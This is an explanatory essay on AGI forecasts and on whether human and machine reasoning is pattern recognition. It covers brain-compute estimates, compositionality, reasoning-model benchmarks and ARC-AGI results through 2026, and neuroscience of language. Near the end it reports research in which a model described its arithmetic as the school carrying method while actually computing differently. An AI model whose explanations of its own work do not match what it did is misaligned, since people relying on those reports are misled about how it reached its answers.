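His paper is theoretical, and the amount of data is a serious obstacle. At 150 words a minute, a scanner that takes one image every two seconds gets a single blurred picture for every five words. A thousand hours in the scanner would cover only nine million words. A fair test would also need a control trained on shuffled recordings, much like the shuffled wiring needed to judge the fly that plays *Doom*. (Donoso works for a neurotechnology company, so he has an interest in the answer.)

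### What follows for forecasts

None of these people has to be right for Kurzweil's forecast of AGI to survive slow progress in neuroscience. AGI arrives when the fastest route succeeds:

T = min(T_brain, T_other)

Suppose reverse engineering has a 10% chance of producing AGI by some year, and all other routes together have a 50% chance. If the two are independent, the chance of AGI by that year is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%. If brain research stopped, that chance would fall only to 50%.

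Allen and Greaves's complexity brake could therefore be real without delaying AGI. Their conclusion also required that nobody could write the software without a deep understanding of cognition, a claim that the progress of neural networks since 2012 has made much harder to defend. Optimists, however, cannot treat the success of other methods as evidence that the brain has a simple design. That success brings a theory of the cortex closer only where AI helps with the research.

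Reverse engineering is now more useful in forecasts as a fallback than as a way to estimate when AGI will arrive. If other methods stall for good, people can still study the brain as a working example, so AGI would be delayed rather than impossible.

### The brain as a measure of computation

Forecasters also use the brain to estimate how much computing power AGI needs. They can do this without knowing how the brain works. The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early estimate in a paper published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He estimated that the retina makes about a million detections of edges or motion ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.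 Kurzweil's 2001 figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ is 200 times higher because he counted connections instead.

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) compares several estimation methods. One multiplies 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes a second and by 1 to 100 operations per spike, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. A single Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, can do about that many low-precision operations a second, so fast enough hardware has clearly not been sufficient. Kurzweil's 2024 book gives a figure of 2.6 × 10¹⁹ for one Google virtual machine, but that seems to be the figure for a cluster of about 26,000 H100s.

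Training a mind takes more computation than running one. In *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra considered several estimates of the computation needed for training. The lowest, 10²⁴ operations, is based on one human life, at 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 30 years. The highest, about 10⁴¹, covers all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history. She gave most weight to estimates in between, for networks of roughly the brain's size trained with current methods. Her median date for AI that transforms the economy was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to around 2040.

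The choice between these estimates matters far more than any error in counting synapses. At one doubling every 16 months, a thousandfold error about the brain changes the date by about 13 years, while the gap between the lowest and highest estimates changes it by about 75. Companies have already passed the lowest estimate, which is the figure for a human life. Meta used 38 times that figure, about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and the model was not an AGI. Either its training was much less efficient than human learning, or a human life is the wrong comparison because it leaves out what evolution had already done.

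Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejects this approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argues that the amount of computation a brain uses reveals very little about how much a very different design would need, just as an animal's energy use is a poor guide to a machine's. He also points out that Moravec used this kind of reasoning in 1988 to predict human-level AI around 2010. Holden Karnofsky, whose organisation commissioned Cotra's report, replied that the estimates still work as a rough upper limit, since engineers can probably find methods at least as good as evolution's blind search. That is a reasonable use for them, but a limit as high as 10⁴¹ operations leaves the date very uncertain.

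### Energy and data

In Quanta Magazine, the neuroscientist Srikanth Ramaswamy says that no neural network could ever run on the brain's 20 watts. Small networks already run on phones with less, so he must mean networks of comparable ability. The energy gap between AI and the brain also depends on what one measures. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 43 seconds. Long reasoning tasks use far more, and companies rarely publish energy figures for their newest models.

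The difference is largest in training. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used around 310 gigawatt-hours to train Grok 4 in 2025, nearly 90,000 times as much. But every copy of a model shares the same training. Divided among 100 million users, the training energy comes to about 3.1 kilowatt-hours each, less than a brain uses in a week. According to the Quanta article, researchers disagree about whether to include the hundreds of millions of years of evolution on the brain's side of the comparison. High energy use makes AI expensive, but is not a reason to think AGI is out of reach.

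The gap in data may matter more. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child has heard fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models (2025) on 36 trillion tokens, or very roughly 27 trillion words, some 270,000 times as many. LeCun objects that children also see, and estimates that a four-year-old has taken in more raw data through the eyes than a language model gets from all its text. But children born blind learn to speak well too, so vision can't be the main explanation for how people learn language from so few words.

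Engineers have closed part of this gap without help from neuroscience. In the first BabyLM competition, in 2023, the best models, trained on 100 million words, did about as well on some language tests as models trained on trillions. They had far less knowledge and reasoning ability than the larger models. If laboratories run short of useful data before they reach AGI, they will have a strong practical reason to find out how the brain learns from so little.

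## How much of human intelligence is pattern recognition: the evidence to 2026

The strongest AI systems learned most of their abilities by finding regularities in huge amounts of text, and they now pass many tests that people regard as tests of reasoning. Kurzweil could take this as support for his claim that most human thought is pattern recognition. His critics would disagree, but much of the dispute is over what "pattern recognition" means.

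### A narrow claim and a wide one

In the narrow sense, pattern recognition means matching an input to a learned category, or filling in its missing parts, because it resembles earlier inputs. Kurzweil's recognisers do this when they identify a smudged letter. In the wide sense, it means any learned mapping from inputs to outputs.

Someone multiplying 47 by 36 on paper remembers that 7 × 6 is 42, which is close to recognition, but also has to carry digits, line up columns and keep track of what comes next. A system that could only match whole problems to stored ones would need 8,100 entries for the pairs of two-digit numbers and about 810 billion for the pairs of six-digit numbers. A person using the procedure needs only the products of single digits and a few rules. Multiplication is therefore only partly pattern recognition in the narrow sense, but entirely so in the wide sense, because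 the person learned all of it.

The broad claim that human intelligence is pattern recognition risks being empty. George Cybenko proved in 1989 that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs, so some network could imitate almost any human ability. If every learned ability counts as pattern recognition, no experiment could refute the claim, and an engineer learns nothing from it about what to build.

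People on both sides slide between the two senses. Overmann (2026), in *Creating Intelligence*, calls subset pattern matching "the fundamental engine of cognition". He means something narrow, a memory that retrieves stored sets of active neurons when part of a set appears. But his framework also includes operations for combining and reordering sets, which do more than match. (He takes the fact that his core algorithm fits into 50 lines of code as a strong sign that it is biologically plausible, though plenty of short programs have nothing to do with the brain.)

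*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the sceptical side, concludes that language models probably match patterns instead of reasoning formally. It also accepts that the models do more than memorise words and can match "more abstract reasoning steps". That description could also fit a student who solves a new equation by applying steps learned from old ones.

Testing the claim requires specifying something that pattern recognition does not need. The main candidates critics have proposed are rules that apply to any input, models of cause and effect, and search through possible solutions.

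### Compositionality

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is compositional, meaning that people build and understand new combinations from known parts and rules. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity and proposed that it arises because both thoughts contain the same parts in different roles, and the mind's operations depend on those roles.

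With 10,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs, a speaker can form 100 billion sentences of the form "noun, verb, noun". That is over 300 times the number of pattern recognisers Kurzweil attributes to the brain, so nobody could store each sentence as a separate pattern.

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought neural networks faced a dilemma. If a network merely associates one pattern of activity with another, it could easily learn one of the two sentences about John without the other, and people's systematicity would be an accident. If the network does represent parts and roles, it is only the hardware for a system of symbols, and the symbols explain the systematicity. The second option is less damaging than they suggested, because an engineer would be glad to have a network that learned to behave like a system of symbols, however it was classified.

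Gary Marcus, who later reviewed Kurzweil's book, made the objection more precise. In work that led to *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he trained simple networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. A person who had seen 1010 copied as 1010 and 0110 copied as 0110 would copy 1111 as 1111, but the networks tended to answer 1110. They had learned each digit separately, and the last digit in training was always 0. A person instead learns a rule with a variable, y = x for any x.

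Even babies seem to learn rules of this kind. Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of invented speech in which every phrase had the form ABA, such as "ga ti ga". When the babies heard entirely new syllables, they listened longer to phrases that broke the pattern, such as "wo fe fe". They could not have done this by remembering the syllables.

Marcus was right about the networks he tested, but other networks can copy things they have never copied before. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) identified parts of transformers that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it, even in random sequences of words. Training on text produced something that works much like a rule with a variable, although the transformer's design made this easier to learn by letting it move information from one position to another.

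### Causes and small samples

*Building machines that learn and think like people* (2017), by Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues, argues that people learn models of what causes what, and use them to explain, imagine and plan. A low barometer reading, for example, is a good sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't make a storm any more likely. Someone who has learned only the pattern knows the probability of a storm given a low reading, but not the probability after the needle is pushed down. Passively collected readings, however many, aren't enough to work out the second probability without some assumption about causes.

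Lake and colleagues also stressed how little experience people need to learn. Their example was *Frostbite*, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. DeepMind's game-playing program trained for the equivalent of 924 hours, nearly 500 times as long as the professional player it was compared with, and scored less than a tenth as much. Later versions came close to the professional's score, but only with the same amount of play. A person can also change goals at once, for instance by trying to get the lowest possible score, whereas the program would have to train again.

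*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) describes a system that learns handwritten characters from single examples, treating each character as the result of a small program that draws strokes. Given one example of an unfamiliar character, the system had to find another among 20 candidates. Its error rate was 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people and 13.5% for a standard convolutional network. Although this is a recognition task, a causal model of how people write did much better than matching shapes. However, the researchers had built in the idea of strokes, which gave their system a head start.

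### What experts recognise

The best psychological evidence for Kurzweil's view comes from chess. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly, a good amateur about eight and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master lost nearly all of this advantage. Chase and Simon concluded that masters see familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, where beginners see individual pieces. Simon later estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks.

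Evidence from blitz chess, which leaves little time to calculate, supports the same conclusion. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) found that blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the differences in players' overall strength. This doesn't show that recognition accounts for 81% of the skill, because players who recognise more chunks may also calculate better, and experts choose better moves when they have longer to think.

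Machines provide a purer test. In 2024 DeepMind researchers trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to judge chess positions without looking ahead. It reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess. Evidently, a great deal of apparently deliberate thinking can be compressed into a single act of recognition. However, the network learned from the judgements of Stockfish, a chess program that searches through millions of positions, so it still depended on search done beforehand.

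### A network that learned to compose

*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), by Lake and Marco Baroni, is the most direct answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Lake and Baroni invented a small language in which some words stood for coloured circles. If "dax" meant a red circle, "dax fep" meant three red circles. Other words alternated two colours or reversed the order of two phrases. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples, with no explanation of the grammar, and then interpreted new combinations. Their answers followed the grammar 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the correct answer was longer than any they had studied.

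Lake and Baroni then trained a standard transformer on 100,000 similar exercises, each with a different made-up grammar. Because word meanings changed from one exercise to the next, the network could not rely on memorising them and had to learn to infer meanings from a few examples and combine them. On the exercise that people had done, it gave the systematic answer 82.4% of the time, and 77.8% for longer outputs. It also made mistakes similar to people's, partly because its training had included such mistakes.

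This result refutes the view that a network needs built-in symbols to combine words as people do, at least for small tasks. When Lake and Baroni applied the method to established tests, the network learned to use new words almost perfectly but got every item wrong when the tests required longer outputs or more complex sentence structures than it had practised. People also bring earlier experience to such an exercise, and a child may need years of practice at combining words before finding it easy. The experiment shows that practice can be enough for a network, but not that children learn in this way.

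### Signs of brittle reasoning, 2024 and 2025

If a system has learned a rule, changes that don't affect the rule should not affect its accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 language models this way. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, into templates with replaceable names and numbers. They then generated 50 versions of each, giving 50 test sets of equal difficulty.

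The scores varied from set to set, by more than 12 percentage points for one of Google's Gemma models and about 15 for one of Microsoft's Phi models. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than on the typical new version, which suggests that some of the originals had leaked into the training data. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, then among the strongest models.

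The variation in scores between question sets is weaker evidence of memorisation than the systematic drop when the numbers were changed. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, its score on a set of 100 has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. Over 50 sets, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 18 points between the best and worst scores, or somewhat less if some questions are always easy. The spread therefore shows only that the models made mistakes, which was already clear from their average scores.

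Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the problems longer. One original problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which comes to $31. Adding a further price cut after 25 minutes brings the answer to $24, and adding a 25% discount on bills above $10 brings it to $18. The models' accuracy fell with each addition, and it fell faster as the problems got longer. This result is less informative than it seems, because an extra clause can add more than one step, and people also make more mistakes on longer problems.

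The most striking test in "GSM-Symbolic" added a clause to each maths problem that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65% across the models, and showing them eight solved versions of the same problem did not reliably help.

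The models had clearly learned to use whatever numbers a word problem contains. Children learn the same thing. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble asked 97 primary school pupils how old a captain was if he had 26 sheep and 10 goats on his ship, and 76 of them combined the numbers to get an answer. Their answers don't show that they cannot reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not give their own problems to people, so the study shows that the models relied on a bad habit, but not that they reason in a fundamentally different way from us.

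An Apple group that included several of the same researchers next tested "reasoning models", which write out long chains of steps before answering (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, *The Illusion of Thinking*, 2025). They used four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. The researchers ran 25 trials for each model at each puzzle size and gave the main models up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer.

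On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both scored zero on hard ones. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which reasoning models failed completely, the models wrote less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 100 correct moves with ten disks, yet failed the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs of people, which needs only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the web contains fewer examples of the river puzzle, which would fit the view that the models depended on familiar patterns.

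Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with the boat used in the tests, so the models had been marked as failing puzzles that can't be solved. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also found unsolvable cases in the tests. Including them was an embarrassing mistake, but it doesn't explain why the models failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

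Lawsen, who credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, also argued that the models could solve the Tower of Hanoi but avoided listing thousands of moves. When he asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate. More importantly, the program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have reproduced it from their training data.

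The limit on answer length doesn't explain the collapse either. By Lawsen's own estimate, the models had room to write out solutions for 12 or 13 disks, yet most had collapsed before nine. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested up to eight disks with a budget of 30,000 tokens, found that no answer ran out of space, and concluded that the token limit was not the main cause.

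Occasional slips cannot explain a fall to nearly zero on the 255-move puzzle. A model that makes independent errors at a constant rate and solves the 31-move puzzle 95% of the time should solve the 255-move puzzle about 66% of the time (0.95 to the power of 255/31), so something must get worse as the list grows. The models may have lost track of where the disks were or, as Lawsen suggests, ended the list early. A person would also have trouble listing 255 moves from memory, but could draw the pegs with a pencil.

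The study established that the models of early 2025 had a real weakness in carrying out long, exact procedures. It did not establish Shojaee and colleagues' concluding suggestion that current methods may be meeting "fundamental barriers". The same methods, with more training and better memory, soon did much better on puzzles that were harder to prepare for.

### The ARC tests, 2025 to 2026

François Chollet, then at Google, designed the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Case and Danger (2026) explain the format in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. A solver sees two to six pairs of coloured grids, each showing a "before" and an "after", and must work out the hidden rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so nobody can memorise them. The rules use only ideas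 nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting and sameness. In the second version, ARC-AGI-2, most puzzles combine two or more rules. People typically spend a little over two minutes on each.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small games with no instructions. In the game cd82, the player finds a container, some paint and a picture in the top left corner. One button rotates the container and another dips it in paint or empties it. The player has to discover what the buttons do and that the goal is to copy the picture, then work out which way to turn the container before each dip. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 failed. It had found the rotation by its fourth step and the paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two into a plan. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mistook cd82 for a game about sand or flooding the board with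 colour.

Critics of pattern recognition predict failures like these. The models acted on a resemblance to a familiar game, such as *Tetris* or *Breakout*. Even when they finished a level, they often relied on a wrong theory that failed on the next. But the scores rose very quickly.

| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | best language model | 3.0% |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | winner of the public competition | 24% |
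| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | best language model | 92.5% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | best language model | 0.5% |
| May 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The competition result is not directly comparable with the others because entrants had to keep their costs low. According to ARC Prize, the winner spent 20 cents per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) identifies the refinement loop, in which a program attempts a single puzzle, then repeatedly checks and improves its attempt, as the year's main theme.

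ARC-AGI-3 scores come from a standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% when OpenAI used two extra settings. One kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other summarised old material instead of deleting it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims a threefold improvement, while The Decoder's scores show a nearly fivefold one, so the two reports may not cover the same set of games. With these settings the model finished all six levels of the game cd82, where no leading model had got past the first under the official rules.

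ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on one with similar memory features. The model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes critics who object that rival developers can't use the second harness. The Decoder reports that Chollet considers general settings fair if every customer can use them and nobody designed them for the test. The 62.7% score is better for comparing companies, but the 99.9% score matters more for deciding whether a machine can solve such puzzles at all.

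ARC Prize doesn't regard either score as proof of AGI, because the games are closed and predictable, unlike most of life. Outsiders also can't check how many similar games OpenAI used in training. Astra is no longer the company's newest model. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model and finds it more intelligent but less useful in many ways, which suggests that a model can be better at hard problems without being more competent in general.

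### What produced the improvement

One reading is that pattern learning on a large enough scale turns into reasoning. Today's models are still neural networks that learn by adjusting weights, and no programmer gave them rules of logic. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, may mostly make it better at choosing steps it could already produce. A common way to test this is to let a model try a problem k times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

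1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt at a problem has a 2% chance of success, 200 independent attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one success. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary models given many attempts caught up with versions trained by reinforcement learning. Shojaee and colleagues found the same on one set of mathematics problems, but the reasoning models kept an advantage on newer competition problems and on puzzles of medium difficulty.

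The other reading is that search, reinforcement learning and written-out steps added something that recognition lacks. A transformer with 100 layers can perform only about 100 operations one after another before it produces a word. If it first writes 1,000 words of working, each word can depend on the ones before, so the chain of operations can be up to 1,000 times longer. Some problems need a long chain. For example, finding where a trail of 5,000 arrows leads generally requires following them in order. Theorists have shown that written steps let transformers solve problems of this sort that they probably couldn't solve otherwise.

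DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero gives a measure of what search adds. Its network alone, choosing moves at a glance, had a rating of 3,055, which is professional level but well short of the best human players. With search it reached 5,185. Under the usual formula, a gap of D points gives the weaker player an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

which for 2,130 points is about one game in 210,000. Without the network, however, the search would have been hopeless. A Go player has around 250 moves to choose from, so there are about 10²⁴ ways to play the next ten, and the program needs recognition to decide which few deserve attention.

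Case and Danger instead used AlexNot, a system with no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the example grids, guided by hand-written detectors for features such as shapes and repetition. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. That score is far below those of the best language models of 2026 but above those of the best models of May 2025. Combining AlexNot with the previous year's winning neural system raised that system's competition score to 31.53%.

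If pattern recognition is meant in the narrow sense, the second reading fits the evidence better. OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol could keep its intermediate reasoning, and its score rose several-fold without the model learning any new patterns. ARC Prize also reports that Astra wrote the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules, in a shorthand it invented, and used them to plan. In the wide sense, the first reading is also true, because the models learned how to choose and check their steps, but a reading that broad rules out very little.

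Kurzweil's own design for a mind had modules for checking consistency and finding analogies, in addition to its recognisers. The success of reasoning models suggests that he was right to include more than recognisers, and that the addition can be simple. A loop that proposes a step, records it and checks the result takes little code, and most of the difficulty lies in learning which steps to propose.

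Neither reading shows how people think. In Marr's terms, the tests compare what two systems compute, and different algorithms can compute the same thing. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of carrying the one. It had learned that explanation from people, but had developed the method it actually used during training. A machine that writes out human-looking reasoning may therefore be solving the problem quite differently, so evidence about human thought has to come from humans.

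### Language and reasoning in the brain

Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has spent years testing whether people use the same parts of the brain for language and for other kinds of thought. She first locates each person's language areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, by finding which areas respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. These areas lie in slightly different places in different people, so averaging brains together can make neighbouring areas look like one.

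In *Functional specificity for high-level linguistic processing in the human brain* (2011), Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher found that the brain's language areas responded little or not at all to arithmetic, memory tasks or music. Many kinds of demanding tasks instead activate the multiple-demand network, a set of areas in the frontal and parietal lobes on both sides of the brain. Similarly, Monti, Parsons and Osherson (2009) found that people mainly used areas outside the language network to judge whether one statement followed from another when the answer depended on words such as "if" and "or". Reading computer code also relies mostly on the multiple-demand network, although code looks like language.

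Scans show which areas are active during a task but not whether the task depends on them, so evidence from brain damage is more persuasive. *Agrammatic but numerate* (Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, 2005) describes three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by damage to the left side of the brain. They could not reliably tell who did what to whom in sentences like "the man killed the lion", but they could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and solve sums with brackets. They had lost systematicity, as Fodor and Pylyshyn described it, in language but not in arithmetic.

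Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018) compared the two networks in 80 patients with brain damage in different places. The amount of damage to the multiple-demand network predicted how much fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, patients had lost. Damage to the language network predicted trouble producing words, but not loss of fluid intelligence. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson conclude from evidence of this kind that people don't need language for many forms of thinking. But the patients had all learned language before their injuries, so studying them can't show whether a person could develop the same abilities without language.

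Other research suggests that particular networks matter less. In a study reported by Infobae, a team led by Aaron Barbey at the University of Notre Dame predicted general intelligence from brain scans of 831 healthy adults, and of another 145 from a second project. A model based on connections across the whole brain was twice as accurate as models based on the frontal and parietal areas alone, and removing any single network made little difference. This is compatible with the findings from patients, because studies of brain damage identify which parts of the brain a person cannot do without, while Barbey's team studied differences between healthy people. Several networks may carry overlapping information about those differences. The team also warns that enlarging isolated components is unlikely to produce AGI, but scans of people are not evidence of what a larger artificial network can do.

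These findings are compatible with Kurzweil's theory of the cortex, because two networks could run the same algorithm on different material, as he thinks vision and hearing do, and still appear separate on a scan. But the findings do count against the idea that reasoning is a by-product of fluent language. Today's language models do most of their explicit reasoning in words, while a man who can't follow a simple sentence can still work through a sum. At least some human reasoning must therefore use another medium, though nobody yet knows how neurons represent its steps.
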